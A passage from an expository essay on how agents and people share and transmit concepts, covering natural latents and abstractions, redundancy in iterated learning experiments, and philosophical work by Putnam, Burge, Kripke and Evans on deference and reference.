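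One agent with eight memory states kept 2.91 bits out of a possible 3. Its states corresponded to regions such as a triangle to the north of the source and a diagonal to the north-east. Separate searches produced other good controllers that divided the grid differently, especially in how they treated the diagonals. All the agents had the same sensors, movements and aim, so the differences arose because the problem has several almost equally good solutions.

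Möller and Polani then used two methods to combine four agents' concepts into a common one. The first assigns a symbol to each starting square so that the symbols share as much information as possible with the agents' memories without containing too much detail. The second uses only the memories. It searches for a variable that, once known, leaves the memories as close to independent of one another as possible, which is the mediation condition applied to agents instead of observations.

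The two common concepts were similar, with conditional entropies that summed to 0.38 bits across both directions. The second concept could have contained "superstition", information that comes from the agents and reflects nothing about the world, but it contained only 0.03 bits of it.

Combining agents also produced a class that none of them had. Möller and Polani computed a common concept from eight agents with four memory states each. The concept could use up to 16 symbols but used nine, one of which stood for the centre of the world. No single agent in any of their experiments had represented the centre. The method gives new symbols to areas that agents classify differently, so their disagreements help show where a square lies.

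They also tried to bring an individual agent into line with the group by shuffling the connections to its four sensor settings and four movements, without changing its controller. There are only 576 ways to do this, vastly fewer than the number of possible controllers, yet some of the rewired agents matched the common concept far better than an agent without the rewiring.

The model is some evidence that combining individuals' imperfect concepts can recover the concept their group shares. But an outside program combined them, and the agents never communicated. The rewiring only relabels an agent's senses and movements, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when agents' bodies differ in more than labeling, such as when one smells the source and another sees it.

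### Water before and after H₂O

A new theory can change beliefs and evidence together. Suppose an early eighteenth-century chemist thinks water is an element, and a modern chemist knows it is H₂O. The modern chemist would expect passing an electric current through water to produce hydrogen and oxygen, with twice as much hydrogen by volume, and the earlier chemist would not. Because their predictions differ, the theorem doesn't apply to everything they could observe.

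It can still apply to the tests whose results they agree on, such as how water freezes, boils and dissolves salt. If each of several tests is enough to identify water, and being water explains why the results are correlated, then water is a natural latent for both chemists over those tests. Each can work out the other's answer to "Is this water?" even if they have different theories of what water is.

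The two chemists may disagree even when they use everyday tests. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron, freezes at nearly 4°C. The older chemist might reasonably call it a different liquid, while the modern chemist calls it a kind of water. The discovery undermined the concept of an element much more than the concept of water. A new theory can therefore overturn one concept and leave a related one almost unchanged, depending on which observations each concept summarises.

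### When mistakes have different costs

Suppose two people hear the same faint churr on the heath and agree on the probability p that it came from a nightjar rather than a mole cricket. One is a planner who must keep builders away from nests, and for her missing a nightjar is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The other keeps the county's official records, and for him a false record is nine times as bad as a missed one.

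Each should write "nightjar" when the expected cost of doing so is lower than the expected cost of not doing so:

(1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) < p × (cost of a miss)

The planner should therefore write "nightjar" when p is above 10%, and the recorder should write it only when p is above 90%. Neither has made a mistake, and discussing birdsong further won't make their lists match.

If the values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the planner and the recorder will disagree about 80% of the sounds. Someone who hasn't seen the recorder's list has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the planner wrote "nightjar" for a given sound, and seeing the list reduces this only to 0.45. So their labels are nearly useless to each other, although both sets are based on p. If they exchange the probabilities instead, each can use the costs to compute the other's list. An agent that expects people with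 different aims to use its classes should probably pass on the finer information and let them draw their own boundaries.

A receiver's aims can also leave it with no way to distinguish the members of a class. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) represents a concept as a list of scores on the dimensions that matter to an agent, and interpretation as a linear map from one agent's dimensions to another's. Suppose Iris scores a heath 5 for its rare birds, 3 for its beauty and 0 as building land. If a developer's map keeps only the last score, her concept of a fine heath becomes zero. The set of inputs that a map sends to zero is called its *null space*. In this model, a concept in the null space can't influence the receiver, no matter how truthful the speaker or how rational the receiver.

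This is a neat way to state the problem, but it is a theoretical model that Amornbunchornvej doesn't test on real people. Linear maps are only an approximation, and a developer can learn to care about birds. The model is most useful as a warning that agreement on the facts may not help when the receiver has no use for the distinction.

### Do agents agree because of the world or because of their data?

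Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that a wide variety of agents will converge on roughly the same abstractions because of how the physical world works. His example is again the gas. He argues that the few quantities that summarise it, such as energy and volume, depend on the gas and not on the agent studying it. Supporters also point to trained neural networks, whose internal representations are often partly similar.

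A recent argument against this hypothesis accepts that the networks agree but explains it differently:

1. The networks learn from photographs and text that people made, mostly about objects of a size that people can see and handle.
2. People designed the cameras and other instruments around human senses and theories, and chose what was worth recording.
3. The networks also share a preference for simple and smooth solutions.
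4. Networks with so much in common would probably develop similar concepts even if the world allowed many other good ones.
5. So their agreement is weak evidence about agents that learn at other scales or from other data.

Adding more kinds of data might not help. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the limits that connect them often involve abrupt changes. An agent that learned from everything might therefore end up with a patchwork of concepts instead of a single system. Even for the gas, someone has to decide which details of the molecules to ignore before energy and volume become a good summary.

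The best reply is that choosing what to observe doesn't determine which quantities will summarise it. People decided to study gases in jars instead of single molecules, but they didn't decide that a few quantities would be enough to predict what the gas does. Another agent that wanted to predict the same gases would find the same quantities useful. An agent that studied only single molecules would have different concepts, but they wouldn't conflict with ours because they would answer different questions. And if that agent had to deal with people, it would need to predict human-scale objects too.

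This reply works well for the theorem, which only guarantees translation between agents who predict the same observations. It is less helpful to someone who hopes that every capable agent will share human concepts, because that person would have to accept that the choice of observations matters. Both sides expect existing networks to be similar, so that similarity can't settle the issue. A fairer test would be to train networks on data from very different scales, give them some of the same events to predict, and see whether they develop matching concepts for those events.

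## How much redundancy does a class need to survive being passed on?

People learn most of their classes from other people, who usually learned them from others, and any learner can get a class wrong. Redundancy, either in the world or in the message, protects a class against such mistakes.

*Redundancy in the world* means that many parts or features of a thing reveal its class. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth gives the example of a gear turning in a gearbox. Anyone can estimate the gear's speed from a small patch of its metal and predict how the other patches are moving. Slater's stable clusters are redundant in this sense, because some of a thing's properties are a good guide to the rest.

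*Redundancy in the message* means that a teacher gives several cues that identify the same class, such as more examples or a description. A class can have either kind of redundancy without the other. Nothing about a woman's looks or habits reveals that she was born on a Tuesday, but her mother can say so ten times. A dog looks, sounds and smells like a dog, but a parent may point one out to a child only once. The child can make up for this by studying more dogs, whereas someone who mishears "Tuesday" can't find the mistake by studying the woman.

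### How much of a dog reveals a dog?

Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents must be strongly redundant, meaning that each observation alone determines them. "Dog" fails this condition if the observations are atoms, because any one atom could just as well belong to a cat.

Weak redundancy requires only that the class is still clear when any one atom is missing, which is too weak a condition. A bank card number meets it, because the check digit lets you work out any one missing digit, but not two. A dog, by contrast, is still recognisable after losing far more than one atom.

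In an online discussion of natural latents, readers looked for an intermediate condition, such as requiring that most random samples of 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. They hoped this would imply the mediation condition, that the atoms are nearly independent of one another given the class. Codes built from exclusive-or, the rule that connected the two switches to the lamp, are counterexamples.

Suppose an imaginary animal has 100 parts, so that 2% is two parts. For every pair of parts, one has a random bit written on it, and the other has the same bit if the animal is a dog and the opposite bit if it is a cat. You can identify the animal from any two parts by checking whether their bits match. One part gives you no information about the animal, since its 99 bits are random either way. But the class doesn't explain how the parts are related. Any two parts are independent until you know the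 animal, and then each fixes a bit of the other. This adds up to 4,950 bits of unexplained dependence over all the pairs.

This construction quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 parts and samples of 20, every part would need to hold about 7 × 10³⁹ bits. One suggestion in the discussion was therefore to limit how much information a part can hold. That probably isn't enough, because a method for sharing secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 gets the same result with about 10 bits per part. The class fixes the height of a random curve at one point, and each part records the curve's height at a different point. It takes twenty heights to determine the curve and recover the class, and nineteen give no information about the class.

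A fixed percentage is a poor measure for real dogs as well as for secret codes, because how much you learn depends on which parts you have. You can learn more about a book's subject from a hundred consecutive letters than from a hundred letters taken from random places, which wouldn't form words. Similarly, a piece of a robot's memory is more useful for identifying the robot's model than an equally large piece of its arm.

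One proposed remedy is for an agent to work up through levels, inferring molecules from atoms, tissues from molecules, and the dog from a few body parts. The reader who proposed this admitted that it doesn't quite work yet. The idea does fit how people learn, since a child who first hears the word "dog" already knows about heads and legs and can identify the dog from its head alone.

### Nine cues and ten retellings

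Redundancy in the message is easier to calculate. Take the word "fep" again, which means either "dog" or "Dalmatian". A teacher gives some cues, each of which points to the wrong meaning 20% of the time, and the learner goes with the majority. With three cues, the learner is wrong if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The learner then teaches someone else in the same way, and so on. If e is the chance of an error in one retelling, the chance that the last learner agrees with the first speaker after n retellings is

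½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ

This counts the cases in which two errors cancel out. The last two columns of the table are for cues that sometimes go wrong together.

| Cues | Error per retelling | Agreement after ten retellings | Error if cues are copies half the time | Agreement after ten retellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 55% | 15.2% | 51% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 65% | 12.9% | 53% |
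| 9 | 2.0% | 84% | 11.0% | 54% |

With one cue, the tenth learner does about as well as chance, even though each learner is right about their own teacher 80% of the time. Nine cues help a great deal, but agreement would still fall to 51% after a hundred retellings. With 21 cues, it would still be 91% at that point. Each extra pair of cues removes a large share of the remaining errors, so a much longer chain needs only a few more cues.

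The learners also have to settle on a meaning at every step. Suppose instead that each learner passed on all nine cues as received, with a new 20% chance of error in each, and only the last learner took a majority. By then each cue would be barely better than chance, and the majority would be right about 51% of the time. Nine cues help mainly because each learner corrects the message before sending it on. An expert who could correct learners along the way would help even more, since errors would no longer accumulate.

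The 84% also depends on the cues going wrong independently. Suppose that half the time all nine are copies of one cue, perhaps because the teacher has nine photographs of the same dog. The error per retelling is then 11%, slightly worse than with three independent cues, and no number of extra cues could bring it below 10%. Even if the cues were copies only a tenth of the time, no number of them would do better than nine independent cues.

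Some experimental evidence suggests that more teachers help. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which each newcomer learned from either one person or five. The chains with five teachers did much better on difficult tasks, such as tying complex knots. However, some of the benefit may have come from copying the best teacher, since learners can see whether a knot holds, and they would have no such test for an arbitrary word like "fep".

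### What survives a very long chain

Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem* treats the world as a game of Telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. Let M₁ be the first message, M₂ the second, and so on, where each depends only on the one before. The theorem is about how much information Mₙ carries about M₁ as n grows.

A message can't contain more information about M₁ than the message it came from, so the uncertainty about M₁ never falls along the chain. It also can't exceed the uncertainty of someone who has heard nothing, so it must level off. *Uncharitable Summary*, a reader's comment on the post, calls this close to a tautology, since it means only that you can't keep losing information forever.

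In Wentworth's informal version, information that isn't perfectly conserved is completely lost. That is right when every retelling has the same error rate, as in the table. Agreement eventually falls to 50% whether the error rate is one in five or one in a thousand. Information survives only if each player can work it out exactly from the message and passes it on exactly.

Later critics pointed out that the theorem doesn't require any single step to be perfect. It requires only that, in the limit, the probabilities you should give to M₁ after hearing Mₙ are the same as those you should give after hearing Mₙ₊₁. For example, suppose that people take more care as the message gets older, so that the first retelling has a 1 in 8 chance of error, the second 1 in 18, the third 1 in 32, and the nth 1 in 2(n + 1)². Every retelling can go wrong, but the chance of agreeing with the first speaker never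 falls below 75%. Wentworth's post also has a section on constraints that are never quite exact.

The critics also point out that the theorem doesn't limit how much information survives. If every player repeats a million-word message perfectly, all of it survives and the theorem still holds. Wentworth sometimes cites the theorem as a reason to expect that distant parts of the world affect each other only through short summaries, but it doesn't establish that the surviving part is short enough to be a useful abstraction.

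*Abstractions as Redundant Information* connects the theorem to redundancy in the world by repeating the resampling from the channel example many times. Each step replaces one part of a thing with a random draw based on the other parts. A gear's speed survives because all the other parts still reveal it, while the vibration of individual atoms is soon lost. Wentworth argues that distant parts of the gear are also independent given whatever survives, though he expects the proof to contain subtle errors.

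A class with a finite number of parts eventually drifts as it is passed on, but more redundancy makes it last longer. Suppose you have 100 measurements of a stick, each typically off by a centimetre. You draw a new length from the measurements, then new measurements from that length, and repeat. The length shifts by about a millimetre each round, and after a hundred rounds it has drifted by about a centimetre. With 10,000 measurements, it would drift by only about a millimetre over the same hundred rounds.

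### Where a drifting class ends up

The learners in the table had no preference between "dog" and "Dalmatian", so their errors led to an even split. Real learners find some meanings more plausible than others. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what happens to a language passed along a chain of such learners.

Each learner hears some examples from the previous one, combines them with a prior, and gets a probability for every possible language. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that the learner picks a language at random with those probabilities, so that a language with a 70% probability gets picked 70% of the time. In that case the chain converges to the prior, and the original language makes no difference in the end. The main steps are:

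1. Suppose that the chance of a speaker having each language already equals the prior.
2. What the next learner hears then has exactly the probabilities that the learner would have expected beforehand.
3. A Bayesian's beliefs after the evidence, averaged over all the evidence that might turn up, equal the prior. So the next learner's chance of having each language equals the prior too.
4. If learners can sometimes move from any language to any other, the chain approaches this balance wherever it starts.

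Their worked example gives Quine's word "gavagai" two possible meanings. Suppose, similarly, that "fep" could mean "dog" or "Dalmatian", and that learners start out 60% sure it means "dog". Each learner sees one object and hears whether it is a fep. Half of the objects are dogs that aren't Dalmatians, the only objects that fit one meaning but not the other, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. If the first speaker means "Dalmatian", the first learner has a 36% chance of thinking it means "dog", the second 50% and the fifth 59%. If the first speaker means "dog", the fifth learner's chance is 60%, so by the fifth learner the original meaning makes almost no difference.

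For learners of this sort, adding redundancy through more examples slows this down but doesn't change the final result, unless transmission is perfect.

A shared preference matters more for learners who always choose the most probable language. Under the same conditions, "dog" ends up with 95% of the speakers instead of 60%. Half of the objects don't distinguish the two meanings, and a learner who sees one of those falls back on the favourite. Any starting preference for "dog" between 50% and 95% gives the same result. If the two meanings disagreed about 90% of the objects instead of half, "dog" would end up with 76%. A community of such learners could agree almost completely about a word because of a slight preference that they all happened to share.

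Kalish (2007) reported an experiment in which people learned the relationship between two quantities from one another's answers, and the answers moved towards the learners' biases as they were passed on. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish used this effect in *Using category structures to test iterated learning* to find out which categories people favour, making each trial from the answers to the previous one.

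Griffiths and Kalish assume that all the learners have the same prior, but agents with different epistemics may have different priors. If Iris and Otto took turns in the chain, the word's meaning could shift back and forth between their preferences. Griffiths and Kalish also assume that the objects people talk about don't depend on the language. Later theoretical work without that assumption found that the final language depends on the structure of the world as well as on the prior. Natural kinds may therefore survive better, since learners could keep returning to a class whose members share many properties.

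### Forty people and 27 pictures

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, passed an invented language down four chains of ten people. It named 27 pictures, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours moving in one of three ways. The first names were random strings of syllables. Each learner studied the names of about half the pictures and then named all of them, and those answers became the next learner's language. Nobody knew they were learning from another participant, and many didn't notice that they were naming pictures they hadn't seen before.

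Kirby and colleagues measured errors by how many letters had to change to turn a learner's word into the previous learner's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The average error fell by 0.75 between the start and the end of the chains. Some later learners reproduced the whole language perfectly, including the half they had never seen.

They could do this because the languages had become much simpler. The number of words had fallen from 27 to 2, 4, 5 and 4 in the four chains. In one chain, everything that moved sideways was "tuge", everything that spiralled was "poi", and bouncing things had a different name for each shape. The words no longer distinguished colour. Identifying one of 27 pictures takes 4.75 bits, and a word in this language provides only 2.1 of them. The classes survived because they had become coarse enough to teach with a few examples.

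A second experiment prevented this. If a word applied to several pictures, the researchers removed all but one of those pictures from the next learner's examples. The final languages had 16, 12, 12 and 23 words, and the average error still fell by 0.43. In one chain, words came to have three parts, for colour, shape and movement, with one exception for a bouncing red circle.

A rough calculation suggests why words with parts last longer. If a learner studies 14 of the 27 pictures, an unrelated name for one picture is missing from the lesson 48% of the time, and its chance of being included ten times in a row is about 1 in 700. But nine of the pictures are blue, and only about one lesson in 6,500 would include no blue picture. A syllable for "blue" is therefore repeated in nearly every lesson, which makes it redundant in the message without any extra work by the teacher.

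Four chains are a small sample. The learners were adults who already spoke languages with this kind of structure, so we can't tell how much of the result came from passing the language on and how much from what they already expected of a language. Griffiths and Kalish would count both the learners' existing languages and the limits of their memory as part of the prior. The filter in the second experiment was also artificial, but *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* notes that later experiments produced structured languages by having people use the words to communicate.

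### Means that only seem independent

The philosopher William Wimsatt thought that scientists rely on much the same kind of redundancy to tell what is real. In his 1981 essay, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), he calls a thing *robust* if several independent ways of detecting or deriving it give the same result. For example, we trust that a table is there because we find its edges in the same place whether we look or touch. The method also includes finding out where the agreement stops and why, since two instruments that give different results for the same object can reveal what is wrong with one of them.

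Wimsatt compares two ways of arranging an argument. An argument that needs ten steps in a row, each with a 10% chance of failing, succeeds only 35% of the time. Three independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with a 10% chance of failing, all fail only once in a thousand times. The second calculation is more optimistic than a majority vote because it assumes that one good argument is enough. A learner with nine conflicting cues can't rely on that assumption, because it doesn't know which cues are good.

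Whether something counts as noise also depends on what one is looking for. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many pictures of Mars so that random specks averaged out and the planet's features became clearer. Averaging also erased the moon Deimos, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists could restore it only because they already knew it was there. A class whose members vary a lot could disappear from a chain of learners in the same way.

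Wimsatt warns mainly about means that only seem independent, and his example comes from biology. *Group selection* is natural selection between whole groups rather than individuals. By the late 1970s, biologists had published a dozen mathematical models of it, and nearly all implied that it would rarely matter. The result looked robust because the models were different and some of their builders were sympathetic to group selection. But when Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection was strong enough to overcome individual selection in the opposite direction.

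Wade reexamined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which on its own made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how many new groups they produce, although differences in reproduction usually matter more to selection. The beetle experiments show that the models' agreement was much weaker evidence than twelve separate results would have been, though they don't show how common group selection is in nature.

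Wimsatt blames a shared habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals, which made the assumptions hard to notice. Good researchers can miss such failures of independence for a long time, because every new result made with the same habit seems to confirm the others. Iris and Otto could have the same problem. If Iris calls a bird a nightjar from its feathers and Otto does so from its song, they seem to have two independent cues. But if Iris labelled her skins and Otto labelled his recordings from the same faulty guidebook, a mistake in the book would appear in both collections, and they would keep agreeing despite the error.

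## Can agents pass on a concept they only partly understand?

Iris and Otto relied on the guidebook because they assumed its writer knew more about nightjars than they did. People rely on others in this way for much of their vocabulary. Someone can talk about elms, arthritis and molybdenum without being able to recognise any of them, and can teach the words to a child who knows even less.

The classical theory of concepts makes it hard to explain how agents could pass on a concept they only partly understand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory, a concept such as BACHELOR consists of a definition, "unmarried man". That definition is supposed to explain how people learn the concept, how they decide what falls under it, and what it actually applies to. Someone who didn't know the definition would then have no concept to pass on.

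### Elms and beeches

Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was the same, a common tree that loses its leaves in winter. But if he had pointed to a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong, so his word "elm" must have applied only to elms.

Putnam challenges a pair of traditional assumptions: that knowing what a word means is just a matter of one's psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the words "elm" and "beech" are swapped. His exact double there has the same vague idea of a leafy tree, but the double's "elm" applies to beeches. The two men are in the same psychological state, so that state can't determine what their words apply to.

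In this case, other people determine what a speaker's word refers to, which Putnam calls the *division of linguistic labour*. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether the metal is really gold. The wearer needs the word "gold" but doesn't need to know the test, because he can consult someone who knows it. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. He suggests that every language community has some words that work this way, though others, such as "chair", don't.

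Putnam also thinks that the world itself helps determine what a word refers to. In another version of Twin Earth, the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, so there were no experts to defer to. Putnam holds that "water" still referred to different liquids on the two planets, because speakers on each meant whatever was the same liquid as their own samples. This requires a stronger assumption than the elm example, which needs only someone who can tell the trees apart, because it lets what a word refers to depend on a structure that nobody has discovered.

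A speaker who defers to others about a word must still know something about what it means. If a man points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, there isn't much point in discussing tigers with him. Putnam thinks that each word comes with a *stereotype*, a conventional idea that speakers must know to count as having the word. The stereotype for "tiger" includes stripes, while the one for "molybdenum" may be only that it is a metal. A stereotype can be useful without fitting every member of the class. An albino tiger is still a tiger, but speakers can recognise most tigers by their stripes.

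How much a speaker must know about a thing to count as knowing the word for it varies between communities. Putnam imagines a people who expect every adult to tell elms from beeches. Their word for elms applies to the same trees as ours, but he considers "elm" only an approximate translation, because someone who knew as little about trees as he does would not count there as knowing the word. Deferring to others therefore gives speakers a class with the same members and a few of the same inferences, but not equal understanding.

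### Three bits out of four

Suppose a wood has 16 equally common species of tree, so identifying a tree's species takes 4 bits. Otto can sort the trees into eight pairs of species but can't tell apart the two species in a pair, such as elm and beech. Looking at a tree therefore gives him 3 bits. Iris, who knows trees well, can supply the last bit by answering one yes-or-no question.

| What Otto wants to do | How well he can do it with 3 bits |
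|---|---|
| Rule out oak, pine or willow when he sees an elm | Perfectly |
| Name the species of a tree | Right half the time, compared with 1 time in 16 for a blind guess |
| Say whether an elm keeps its leaves all winter | Perfectly, since neither elms nor beeches do |
| Say whether an elm could catch Dutch elm disease | No better than tossing a coin |
| Find the 100 elms among 1,600 trees | He can give Iris a list of 200 trees to check |
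| Tell a visitor that a tree is an elm, after hearing so from Iris | Perfectly |

Three quarters of the information is enough for some tasks but useless for others, depending on whether they require telling apart the two trees that Otto confuses. He is most useful as a filter, since he spares Iris from examining seven eighths of the trees.

The last row shows how someone can pass on more than he understands. Otto's own look at the tree leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its species, but his report of what Iris told him leaves none. This works only for trees that Iris has already judged, so in a new wood Otto is back to supplying 3 bits. It also depends on how accurate she is. If she were wrong about one tree in ten, her answer would supply only 0.53 bits.

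A visitor who hears Otto say "elm" can't tell whether he is repeating Iris or guessing. The visitor gets all 4 bits if Otto is repeating her, but only 3 if he is guessing between the pair. Partial understanding does the most harm when speakers don't indicate which they are doing.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's elm concerns what a speaker's words apply to. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues that other people also help to determine what someone believes. His argument has three steps:

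1. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis. He has had it for years, it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and he knows that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
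2. Now imagine the same man, with the same body, sensations and history up to his visit to the doctor, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community, "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has had no other way to acquire the concept. So he has never believed that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true.

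The man is the same inside in both situations, so his beliefs must depend partly on how the people around him use the word. Philosophers call this view social externalism. A review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts it with Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". The reviewer explains that Burge thinks meanings are in the head, but that one has to look outside it to say which meanings they are.

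If Burge is right, the patient and the doctor share a concept even before the correction, although they draw different conclusions from it. Because they share it, the doctor can contradict the patient instead of just talking about something else.

An individualist, who thinks that a person's thoughts depend only on what is inside that person, can reply that the patient has a different concept, "tharthritis", which means an ailment of the joints or the thigh. On this account his belief was true, and the doctor corrected only his English. This fits how he sorted his symptoms, but it fits his reaction less well. Someone who had been right all along might have answered, "You use the word more narrowly than I do." This patient drops his claim and looks for another diagnosis, which suggests that he had meant the same disease as the doctors from the start.

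Åsa Wikforss has offered individualists another way to answer Burge. She points out that his case treats the patient's mistake as a mistake about the concept. If it is an ordinary factual mistake about a disease, the case doesn't show that someone can have a concept without fully understanding it. Sawyer (2003) replies in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* that social externalism doesn't have to rest on incomplete understanding. Conceptual and factual mistakes are as hard to separate here as they were for Davidson's friend with the yawl. "Arthritis" covers a family of diseases, so doctors partly decide where its boundary lies.

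A listener can often act without settling the dispute between Burge and the individualist. Suppose the patient adds that his father had arthritis too. The doctor can rely on this if the patient is repeating a diagnosis, but if he is inferring it from his father's limp, the father may have had a problem in his thigh instead. The two views describe the patient's belief differently, but on either one the doctor should ask how he knows.

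### How Madagascar moved

The patient could ask his doctor, but speakers often defer to people who are themselves deferring. In *Naming and Necessity* (1972), Saul Kripke argued that a name can pass along such a chain even if none of the speakers knows much about its bearer. A man who cannot say anything that distinguishes the physicist Richard Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann can still talk about Feynman, because his use of the name goes back through other speakers to Feynman himself.

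In Kripke's rough account, a name starts with a "baptism", in which someone gives it to a thing. Each person who learns the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) quotes Kripke's example of a break in this chain of speakers, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would suit a pet aardvark.

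A name passed along a chain of speakers can still refer to the same person when the speakers have false beliefs about him. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved a famous theorem. Kripke imagines that Gödel stole the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. In that case, people who said "Gödel" would still have been talking about Gödel, but their belief that he proved the theorem would have been false.

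In 1973 Gareth Evans described a chain of speakers that failed to preserve what a name referred to, although everyone in it seems to have had the right intention. "Madagascar" was originally a corrupted name for part of the African mainland, probably Mogadishu. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and described the place as a great island. He meant to use the name as the sailors did, and his readers meant to use it as he did, but it now refers to an island that none of the early speakers had in mind.

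In Michaelson's simplified history, the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias is blown off course in about 1500, sees a large island where his map shows "Madagascar", and uses that name for it. Dias's crew actually called the island Saint Lawrence, and people began using the older name for it some time later. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, not the seventeenth.

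Evans also imagined a nurse who accidentally switches two babies after their mothers have named them, and nobody ever finds out. One boy grows up as "Jack" only because a woman gave that name to the other baby, but by the time he is forty, "Jack" surely refers to him.

Burgess uses the distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* beliefs and intentions to explain why "Madagascar" changed its reference when "Gödel" would not have. *De re* beliefs and intentions concern a particular thing, while *de dicto* ones concern whatever fits a description. Sailors who landed on the island could point to it and say "this place", but nobody who says "Gödel" has met Schmidt or uses the name in any other way that would attach it to him.

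Philosophers have tried to repair Kripke's account in several ways. Evans thought that a name refers, roughly, to the main source of the information its users associate with it. Michael Devitt proposed that each use of a name prompted by seeing something counts towards the name referring to that thing, so that enough uses on the island eventually change what the name refers to. Michaelson objects that both proposals need a complicated system for weighing old uses against new ones. Devitt's view also implies that the sailors kept making false statements about the mainland for some time after they landed.

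Michaelson's own proposal, *Futurism*, is that later events can settle what an earlier use of a name was. Dias's use of "Madagascar" was an accidental baptism if people went on using the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions about the island, but it would have been a mistake if nobody had followed him. Michaelson compares this with Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on *Heebie Jeebies*, which became the first instance of scat singing only because other singers took up the style.

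This explains why nobody could have dated the change as it happened, but it leads to odd results elsewhere. Michaelson imagines a hermit on Madagascar who is moved overnight, while asleep, to an identical island on Twin Earth. Most philosophers would say that "Madagascar" keeps meaning the old island for quite a while, although the hermit's first words on the new island may begin a new practice. Michaelson prefers to say that the hermit takes part in both practices at once. This creates a real ambiguity for a listener, and the best way to resolve it may be to ask the hermit to point.

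### What keeps a chain in place

A speaker can't detect an error just by intending to defer, because they don't know what the right answer would be. The chain needs another way to expose mistakes.

Contact with instances is the most obvious candidate for keeping a chain in place, but it works only if later speakers meet the same thing, or the same kind of thing, that earlier speakers met. Polo's European readers had no contact with either place for some two centuries, so they had nothing to compare with his description. Contact with the wrong thing eventually moved the name, and the switched baby's family saw him every day.

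Experts can provide that connection. A sailor who knew the mainland town and had seen a European map could have pointed out the mistake, as the doctor did to the patient. This works only if the expert hears the mistake and the speaker is willing to accept correction. Arthritis patients talk to doctors, but few of Polo's readers can have talked to anyone who traded on the East African coast.

If a concept picks out a stable class, learners can recover it even when nobody remembers its original use. There are many similar elms, as there are many similar dogs, so a learner who has one mislabelled tree can find the error by looking at others. A place name refers to only one place, so a speaker who attaches it to the wrong island has no other examples to check it against.

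Some classes are stable only for certain purposes. Putnam's example is "jade", which names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that have different chemical compositions but the same unusual texture. A jeweller who asks a chemist whether a stone is "the same stuff" as her bracelet, and defers to the answer, may find it useless for her purposes. When two kinds of expert use a word differently, a speaker who intends to mean whatever the experts mean has not settled which meaning she intends.

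### Knowing when to ask

The division of linguistic labour works best when people know what they don't know. Otto does little harm if he asks Iris whenever he sees an elm or a beech. If he wrongly thinks he can tell them apart, he will never ask her and will mislabel about half of them.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested a related kind of overconfidence in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required detailed knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. On average, their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory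 depth*.

The ratings fell less when people had to recall facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for procedures or the plots of films. So general overconfidence, or embarrassment at having to write something down, can't fully explain the drop. People may rarely find out how shallow their explanations are, because they can work out an answer by looking at a device's parts, and they mistake this for knowledge they already had.

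The result bears mainly on equal understanding, and less on whether people can recognise members of a class. Putnam knew that he couldn't identify an elm. Later experiments by Jonathan Kominsky and Keil come closer to his case. They asked people to estimate how many differences they could list between the meanings of two similar words, and then to list them. Both adults and children overestimated, children more so. The researchers suggest that people mistake knowledge they could get from others for their own. If so, deferring to others may partly hide the need to defer, because people feel they understand a word when they can use it well in conversation.

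### Beliefs in quotation marks

The anthropologist Dan Sperber describes how someone can sensibly hold a belief without fully understanding it. In his example, a teacher tells a girl called Lisa that there are male and female plants. Lisa knows what "male" and "female" mean for people and animals, but she can't see how they would apply to a daisy. She accepts the idea without working out what it implies, by storing it inside another belief she does understand, roughly "what the teacher says is true, and the teacher says that there are male and female plants."

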